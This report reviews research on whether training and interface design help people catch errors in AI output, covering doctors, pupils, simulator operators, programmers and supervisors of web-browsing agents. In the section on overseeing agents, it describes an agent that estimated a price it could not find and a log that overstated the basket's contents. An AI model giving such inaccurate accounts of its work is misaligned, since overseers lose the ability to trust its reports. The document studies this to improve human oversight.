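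The trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable, but it can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. If untrained doctors would also have lost 14 points, the 20 hours achieved nothing, but if they would have lost 28, the course halved the harm. A later trial of warning signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited only trained doctors, so it can't show whether training helps either. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning doctors to take the course now or later, then testing both groups when only the first has taken it.

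The newsletter AI-Rx nevertheless cites Qazi and colleagues' result as evidence that training fails, writing, "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem." It also attributes the 14-point drop to "AI exposure", although both groups could use the AI and only its errors differed.

Older research supports this pessimism. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the automation experiments, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The evidence supports that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, but Manzey's own experiments show that some kinds of training can reduce the bias a good deal.

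### What pupils did after a two-hour workshop

Unlike the doctors' trial, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) included an untrained group. Its workshop, taught to pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school, explained why chatbots give incomplete or wrong answers. Pupils then practised judging prompts and answers in small groups. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems that the workshop hadn't covered.

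Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Three of the six suggested prompts left out information the chatbot needed, so they tended to produce poor answers.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a poor prompt | 48.5% | 33.3% |
| Rejected a good prompt | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

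The second row works like a false-alarm rate. It was slightly higher among pupils who had attended the workshop, but the difference could be due to chance. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the first two rows, was about 0.6 with the workshop and 0.4 without it. The pupils may have become better at telling the prompts apart, but the researchers' own test for this was not statistically significant (p = 0.228). The workshop may only have made them more willing to reject whatever the worksheet suggested.

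The difference in follow-up questions is more encouraging, because it is large and the questions came after answers that were likely to be poor. Pupils who had attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately by the researchers' measure, and their final scores were modestly higher.

But the workshop didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, and nobody planted errors for them to find. Asking a follow-up question only gets pupils another answer from the same chatbot. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and the researchers had to drop 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were less conscientious than their classmates, leaving them out would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

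### Letting people meet the mistakes

The spacecraft life-support simulator allows a cleaner comparison between hearing about an aid's failures and experiencing them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students learned to supervise the system, and the researchers kept the results of 23. All the students were told that the automated aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it failed to report two of the ten faults. These students had to write down every fault they noticed, and an experimenter then told them how they had done, so they couldn't overlook the aid's failures.

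Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, gave no response to the tenth, handled the next two correctly, gave no response to the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and silent faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first silent fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed the second silent fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

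Students whose training included faults that the aid failed to report checked the instruments more often while the aid reported no problem (19.06 clicks a minute, compared with 14.43 for the other students), and far fewer of them missed the first unreported fault. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did, and were just as likely to follow a wrong one. They had learned that the aid could miss faults, but apparently kept trusting its diagnoses.

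The groups were tiny. The percentages for the first silent fault probably represent two of 11 students and eight of ten, with a couple of students from the warned group missing from the count. Still, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance, even in groups this small.

The second row shows that the warned students soon caught up with the trained ones. They seem to have learned about as much from a single silent fault during the session as the others had learned from training. They could learn this way because an unnoticed fault in the simulator soon drives the oxygen or pressure out of range. On the job, people can learn from experience only about the mistakes that come to light. A lawyer gets no signal if the judge misses a case the AI invented, and neither does an analyst if nobody questions a wrong total.

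Related work from the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned about them, but they watched the instruments no more closely when the aid was silent. Checking more didn't protect everyone, since Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in one of these experiments still followed a wrong diagnosis.

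The larger experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues suggests that experiencing the right kind of failure can prevent commission errors too. Of the 44 students who received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, two (4.5%) followed another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%).

Among students who worked for two hours, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the rest. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and recovered slowly, without reaching the other group's level, but they kept checking at a high rate for the whole session. Two of the 22 students who met the second wrong diagnosis after two hours followed it, compared with none of the 22 who met it after half an hour. The groups were too small to tell whether the effect of the early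 failure was fading.

This is a reason to show people several kinds of mistake when training them with current AI. An accountant who has seen a chatbot add up a column wrongly may start checking totals but still accept a summary that leaves out a liability. Omissions need special attention because, as with the silent faults, nothing on the screen prompts a check.

Bahner and colleagues don't report how often either group rejected correct diagnoses, so we can't tell from the 4.5% and 18.2% whether the students became better judges or only more suspicious. The extra readings that students opened are a good sign, because someone who just distrusted the aid could have rejected its diagnosis without opening any.

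### Planted bugs in a programming course

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland that planted errors in AI-written code. In a graded assignment, 917 students asked an AI to write short programs, such as one that counts the negative numbers in a list. The course software ran each program against hidden tests. If the program passed, the software had the same AI model insert a small bug, made sure that the program still ran but now failed a test, and gave the student the broken version.

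One bug made the code count every negative number twice, and another made a loop start one place past the end of the list. Students knew the AI was likely to make mistakes, but they didn't know which bugs the software had inserted and which the AI had made.

| | Planted bug | AI's own bug |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Student wrote a new prompt instead | 31.5% | 51.7% |
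| Next attempt succeeded | 89.9% | 51.2% |
| Typical (median) size of edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

The table covers the first buggy program in each session. The planted bugs were easier to fix partly because the software made them by changing a line or so of a working program. The AI's own bugs often came from a misunderstanding of the task, and students had to explain more clearly what they wanted.

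This is useful practice at repairing code, but it doesn't measure a catch rate, because the students didn't have to notice that anything was wrong. The software told them that the code had failed and showed them the failing test. In the tennis club's case, that would be like doing the hard part for the programmer by pointing out that the function gives the wrong answer for bookings at 9–10 and 10–11.

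The exercise might also teach students to expect too many errors. About 93% of the programs they received were broken, so a student who assumed every program had a bug would have been right almost every time. The same assumption would produce false alarms on most programs from a model that is usually right. Teachers could mix in more correct programs, hide the test results and ask students whether each program was ready to submit. Students would then practise noticing bugs, and teachers could count both the bugs students caught and their false alarms.

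Students' comments were mostly positive. One compared the exercise to chess puzzles, which train players to spot tactics in real games. About 52% agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix. But the study had no comparison group and no later test, so it can't show whether the students caught more bugs in their next assignment.

### Drilling a procedure

People who know that AI makes mistakes may still not know what to do about them. In a drill, they practice a routine, such as solving the problem themselves before reading the AI's answer, until they do it without being reminded.

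The students in the life-support simulator had this kind of training. Before they saw the aid, they spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, including which readings distinguish one fault from another. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students stopped over the session opening readings that were helpful but not essential, yet they kept opening more than 90% of the essential ones. But some students opened all the readings they needed and still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis.

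So people can follow the steps of a check they were drilled in without paying the attention that makes it work. Writing down what each step shows, for example "nitrogen flow: low", before deciding might help. The researchers asked students for this information only after the decision, so they didn't test whether writing it down earlier would have prevented the error. Everyone in these experiments had learned the routine, so the results don't show how much worse untrained people would have done.

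The fact-checkers' habit of lateral reading also suits a drill because it takes only a few steps. But we can't infer from their high scores what pupils would gain from learning those steps, since the fact-checkers had other advantages. A lesson should be judged on trustworthy pages as well as misleading ones, because a pupil who learned to distrust every unfamiliar organisation would have rightly rejected the College of Pediatricians and minimumwage.com, but also plenty of sound pages.

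Demonstrating good habits is less demanding than drilling them, but probably less effective. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) followed a course at Boston University from January to May 2026. In one of its three sections, the instructor gave nine demonstrations of 10 to 15 minutes each, none of which had students practise a checking routine. Some showed which programming jobs students could safely hand to an AI, and two showed how to test AI models on problems, including some from the course.

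At the start and end of the semester, the researchers asked students in all three sections what they did to check an AI's answer. Students could mention more than one method.

| What students said they did | Start (100 students) | End (99 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem again | 25 | 30 |
| Followed the AI's steps | 34 | 26 |
| Compared with course materials | 13 | 16 |
| Compared with online sources | 8 | 14 |
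| Checked very little, or only sometimes | 5 | 12 |

The changes in the first two rows are good, because solving the problem again is the better check if the AI starts from a wrong number, as in the syrup example. The increase in the last row is bad, but some of it may come from new users. The share of students who had never used AI for the course fell from 33% to 6%, and students who don't use AI have nothing to check.

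These figures combine students who saw the demonstrations with students who didn't, so they can't show what effect the demonstrations had. Of the 60 students who had attended at least one demonstration, 25 said the demonstrations had at least somewhat changed how they used AI, and 21 said they hadn't changed it at all. The lead researcher also taught the section that received the demonstrations, which makes it hard to separate their effect from the teacher's.

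All of this is self-reported. Language models sorted the students' written answers into categories, and no person checked a sample of the sorting. Most students agreed that they could tell whether an AI's solution was correct, but the researchers didn't give them any solutions to judge, so the study has no catch rate or false-alarm rate.

### Does the lesson last?

Clerc and colleagues waited two days before testing their pupils, and the simulator experiments tested students within hours. An employer who pays for a course needs to know whether staff will still be checking six months later, on work very unlike the exercises.

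Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a way to test whether practice has lasting effects. People would be randomly assigned to practise judging claims in one of several ways, then judge new claims after a delay without AI. One group would see an AI's verdict straight away during practice. Another would see the evidence and record a judgement before seeing the verdict. A third would practise without AI, and a fourth would do something unrelated. The main measure is

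lasting effect = later accuracy after one kind of practice − later accuracy after another

The measured effect of practising with AI depends on the comparison group. Suppose that three months later, people who practised with AI judge 65% of new claims correctly, people who practised without it judge 70% correctly, and people who didn't practise judge 60% correctly. The lasting effect of practice with AI is then a gain of five percentage points compared with no practice, but a loss of five compared with practice without AI. A company that tested only one of these comparisons could conclude that the AI taught people well or that it held them back, depending on which one it chose.

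Using new claims is also essential, because someone who remembers that a claim was false can get it right again without having learned how to check.

Some research that Trattner reviews gives reason to worry that using AI between lessons may weaken people's own judgment. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, an AI helped people judge claims while they were using it. But their accuracy before each session didn't detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI fell over the weeks. The study had no group without AI, so something else, such as boredom, may explain the fall. In a study of colonoscopies, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards, though other things may have changed over the same period.

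Skills don't always fade, however. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students who had used the aid could still diagnose faults by hand, and had gained about as much from practice as students who had worked without it. The only students who fell behind were those whose aid had also carried out the repairs. They were worse at controlling the system manually, which the aid had been doing for them. The experiment lasted only a few days, so it can't rule out a slower decline.

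Trattner's test takes the AI away, so it measures whether people can judge claims on their own. It doesn't measure whether they keep checking AI, because someone who can judge a claim may still not bother when an answer is already on the screen. To measure the habit, the later test should leave the AI available, mix a few planted errors into mostly correct answers, and give no reminder to check.

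Such a trial would have to be much larger than the ones so far. If a course raised the catch rate from 40% to 50% and each person saw one planted error, researchers would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Planting several errors per person would reduce the number of people needed, but noticing the first error may make them more alert to the rest, as the first silent fault did in the simulator.

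## Can tools make people check better?

Training works only if people remember to check after the course is over, whereas software can prompt them every time. In experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the interface made them pause before seeing the AI's advice or put links to sources beside it, but they still accepted nearly half or more of the wrong answers. It is also hard to tell whether a tool made people check more carefully or just pointed out which answers to distrust.

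### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface or rule that makes people think before they can see or accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed pictures of meals to 199 people in the United States and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested a swap, but on a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate.

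In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw the suggestion and a short explanation. In the forcing designs, they had to wait 30 seconds, answer before seeing the suggestion, or click a button to reveal it. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown straight away | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
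| Right across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs undid a little under half of the harm from wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the suggestion was good. The averages imply that they were right on about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion straight away. When Yan's trainee teachers answered first, they may also have been misled less by wrong suggestions but helped less by good ones. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one.

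*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants mildly disliked the forcing designs. On a five-point scale, they rated these designs as slightly more complex (2.95 against 2.64) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), though the second difference could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong, which is a bigger problem for anyone choosing software by user ratings. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist, told the magazine that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, while professionals in medicine or law may put up with them.

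Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but their figures are less clear-cut. When the AI was wrong, these people's success at picking the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29%, but everyone else's also rose, from 9% to 26%. The gap is wider for the whole task, which included choosing a good replacement. Success there rose from 2% to 11% for people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% for the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. Those who enjoy effortful thinking also liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

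Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of the three forcing designs reduced the influence of the AI's recommendations.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on people checking the work of AI systems that set out a plan before they write. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of them. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

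People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who got the what-if questions accepted the most. But neither group differed significantly from the people who got no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that forcing people to check works better than leaving them alone. Users also found the what-if questions more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design based on users' opinions.

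A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, reverses the order of the four groups, with the assumptions group least accurate. It also reverses the difference between faulty and sound drafts. This analysis most likely counted accurate answers as inaccurate, but the result deserves little weight until the researchers resolve the discrepancy.

Designers also need to consider which action they make harder. Forcing makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking, but a form that requires a typed correction discourages people from objecting.

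### Pointing at the doubtful parts

The easiest way to encourage doubt is a notice saying that the AI can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to chatbots offered by companies, hospitals and other organisations. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail worked better, and helped people recognise errors in three kinds of task.

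People usually consult an organisation's chatbot to get something done, not to assess it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was on another page of its website. Customers had little reason to check the chatbot's answer against that page.

Qazi and colleagues tested labels on individual AI answers in their June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a confidence rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning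 than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the trial's registration, the light's color depended on the average confidence in the recommendation, as rated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. GPT-5.1 is the model behind ChatGPT-5.1, so only two of the three ratings came from other systems.

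The doctors therefore got a second opinion on each case as well as a reminder to think. If the light was red for the three flawed recommendations and green for the others, a doctor could catch all three errors by rejecting every red one, without checking anything. The doctor's score would rise without any improvement in checking habits, and the benefit would disappear the first time the light was wrong. The same group saw both the accuracy figure and the light, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed.

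The trial's abstract reports one score for all six cases and doesn't separate right advice from wrong. If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. But the light may also have encouraged doctors to accept good advice. Shi and colleagues' results with assistants show that people's overall accuracy can rise while they catch fewer mistakes.

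Planting errors in the recommendations may also make the light look better than it would be in practice, because GPT-5.1 may have been rating claims it would never have made. In a hospital, it would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models would share some of them. A better test would use the AI's natural errors, record which references doctors open, and then remove the light for a few cases. If the doctors still caught more errors, they would have learned something about checking.

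Blanchard and colleagues found the same gap in other research. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether people doubted it or tried to verify it.

### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

Another approach is to put the evidence next to the answer. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues wrote hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each of the 308 participants saw eight answers from a fictional assistant, half of them wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

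| What came with the answer | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Without links, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. With links, people rejected wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. They caught the most errors when they saw links and no explanation.

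Adding an explanation to the links lowered the catch rate by 8.7 points and the false-alarm rate by 6.5 points. If those rates held for a better assistant, the explanation would raise overall accuracy if the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time, even though people would catch fewer mistakes.

Explanations mislead people because an AI can produce a good one for either a right or a wrong answer. The researchers asked ChatGPT to justify the right answer and, separately, the wrong one. When there were no links, participants rated the justifications 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so the explanations gave them almost no help in telling the two apart. The explanations still satisfied participants, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

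*AI Watchdog* reports that in five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the explanation was easier than doing the task. Suppose an AI searches 400 invoices for duplicates. If it names two invoices, an accountant can compare them in seconds. But if it reports that there are no duplicates and describes how it searched, the accountant has to search all 400 again to verify that.

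*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments that fit this account. One asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network, and the other asked 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. In both, people could compare the explanation with the problem on the screen. The researchers gave some people only part of the explanation, hoping to make them think. The partial explanation reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but the full explanation reduced it more.

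An AI's explanation sometimes contains evidence that its answer is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the assistant said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 16.7% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planned them, so those questions may just have been easier. People still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, so software could highlight the contradictions, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

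Links have a similar limitation, because 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open them. Opening links also increased the time people spent on a question from about one minute to two. Users may open even fewer links when nobody is watching. In a separate study, participants who thought aloud in front of a researcher opened links at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

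Experts also accept some wrong AI answers when the AI cites sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered clinical questions alone and then with an AI that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI. But doctors who had the right answer kept it 64.6% of the time when the AI was wrong, and doctors who had the wrong answer kept it 35.7% of the time when the AI was right. That gives a d′ of about 0.7, higher than in Berger and colleagues' datasets but lower than in the face-matching experiment. These figures don't compare cited with uncited answers, so they can't show what effect the sources had.

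### Overseeing an agent's long run

Checking gets harder when an AI agent works through dozens of web pages and leaves a record of every step. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The employees ran three tasks at once, as people might at work, and could read the agent's plan, follow a written log, look at screenshots and take over the browser.

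In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. Another person, ordering food, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket, but the basket contained two.

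The researchers then tried shorter summaries. Twelve people, most of them from the first study, judged finished tasks using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with linked screenshots, or a checklist. The checklist showed which requirements the answer met and which assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Recognised a wrong answer | Recognised a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% |
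| Written answer with linked screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the errors were to find. The reasons people gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can visit the right website, look for the right price and still copy the wrong number, and a flowchart of its steps would look the same whether or not the number was right.

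A list of assumptions draws attention to choices the agent made without asking. In the earlier syrup example, a line reading "assumed 125 mg in 5 ml" would prompt the nurse to check the strength on the bottle. The list can't help with an error that isn't an assumption, such as a misread price.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A tidy checklist may have the same drawback as a fluent explanation, because it makes the work look already checked.

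Experts may do better with a display of the results themselves. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) studied a team of AI agents that ran X-ray measurements on nanoparticle samples at a US national laboratory. One scientist supervised them through three sessions totalling more than 50 hours. A lead agent assigned work to specialist agents, which controlled the instrument, analysed data and chose where to measure next.

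The scientist caught 12% of the specialist agents' known errors in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third. These shares count only errors that somebody caught, so they overstate the scientist's true catch rate if any errors went unnoticed. If the team had missed one error for every two it caught, the 26% would fall to about 17%. The agents also fixed many errors before a person needed to step in, so a low share doesn't prove that the scientist was careless.

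The scientist caught several mistakes by looking at plots. In one case, the scientist had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct, but the code wasn't applying it properly. Agents could find many faults by reading code and logs, while the scientist could recognise a result that made no physical sense. The agents also corrected the scientist over a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

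The evidence comes from one scientist and one laboratory. An AI model identified the errors from the transcripts and decided who had caught them. A person who reviewed samples of the model's reconstructions of what happened agreed with 62% to 86% of them, depending on the sample.

### Planting errors at work

Airport screeners, like people reviewing a good AI's output, are looking for something rare, which makes it easier to miss. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes threat image projection, a method many countries require. The scanner adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots the image is immediately told that the threat was fake, and screeners whose monthly scores fall below the standard have to retrain.

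*A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) cites earlier studies in which projected threat images made screeners more attentive and better at finding threats. According to the research on probe trials, airports have mainly used them for training and monitoring, and the images can serve those purposes without improving the detection of real weapons. That research also reports experiments in which mixing artificial targets into a search for rare ones helped.

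The planted images have to be convincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some have visual flaws or show implausible situations, which could make the system less effective. Screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. Odd wording can give away a planted error in AI text in the same way.

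The nearest equivalents for AI output are Peh and colleagues' test for job candidates and the Auckland programming course, but neither is an ongoing drill for people who review AI output at work.

The signal-detection model used earlier can roughly estimate what such a drill might achieve. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 letters, ten of them wrong, and the reviewer considers misses and false alarms equally bad. The model predicts that the reviewer will catch about 3% of the errors, or less than one. Adding 100 letters with planted errors, so that one letter in ten is wrong, raises the predicted catch rate to about 32%, or three of the ten real errors. But the model also predicts that the reviewer will wrongly change about 16 of the 990 correct letters, up from less than one.

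In this model, the reviewer objects more readily but is no better at recognising an error. The employer gains only if a missed error does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm, not counting the time spent on 100 extra letters. Airports easily meet this condition because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily. A hospital checking drug doses might meet it too, but a firm checking routine newsletters probably wouldn't.

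A small drill could be worth running just to measure performance, because planting errors would let the employer work out what share of them reviewers catch, which ordinary work can't show. As in training, the employer would need to plant several kinds of error. The software would also have to remove each one as soon as the reviewer made a decision, so that a letter with a deliberately wrong dose could never reach a patient.
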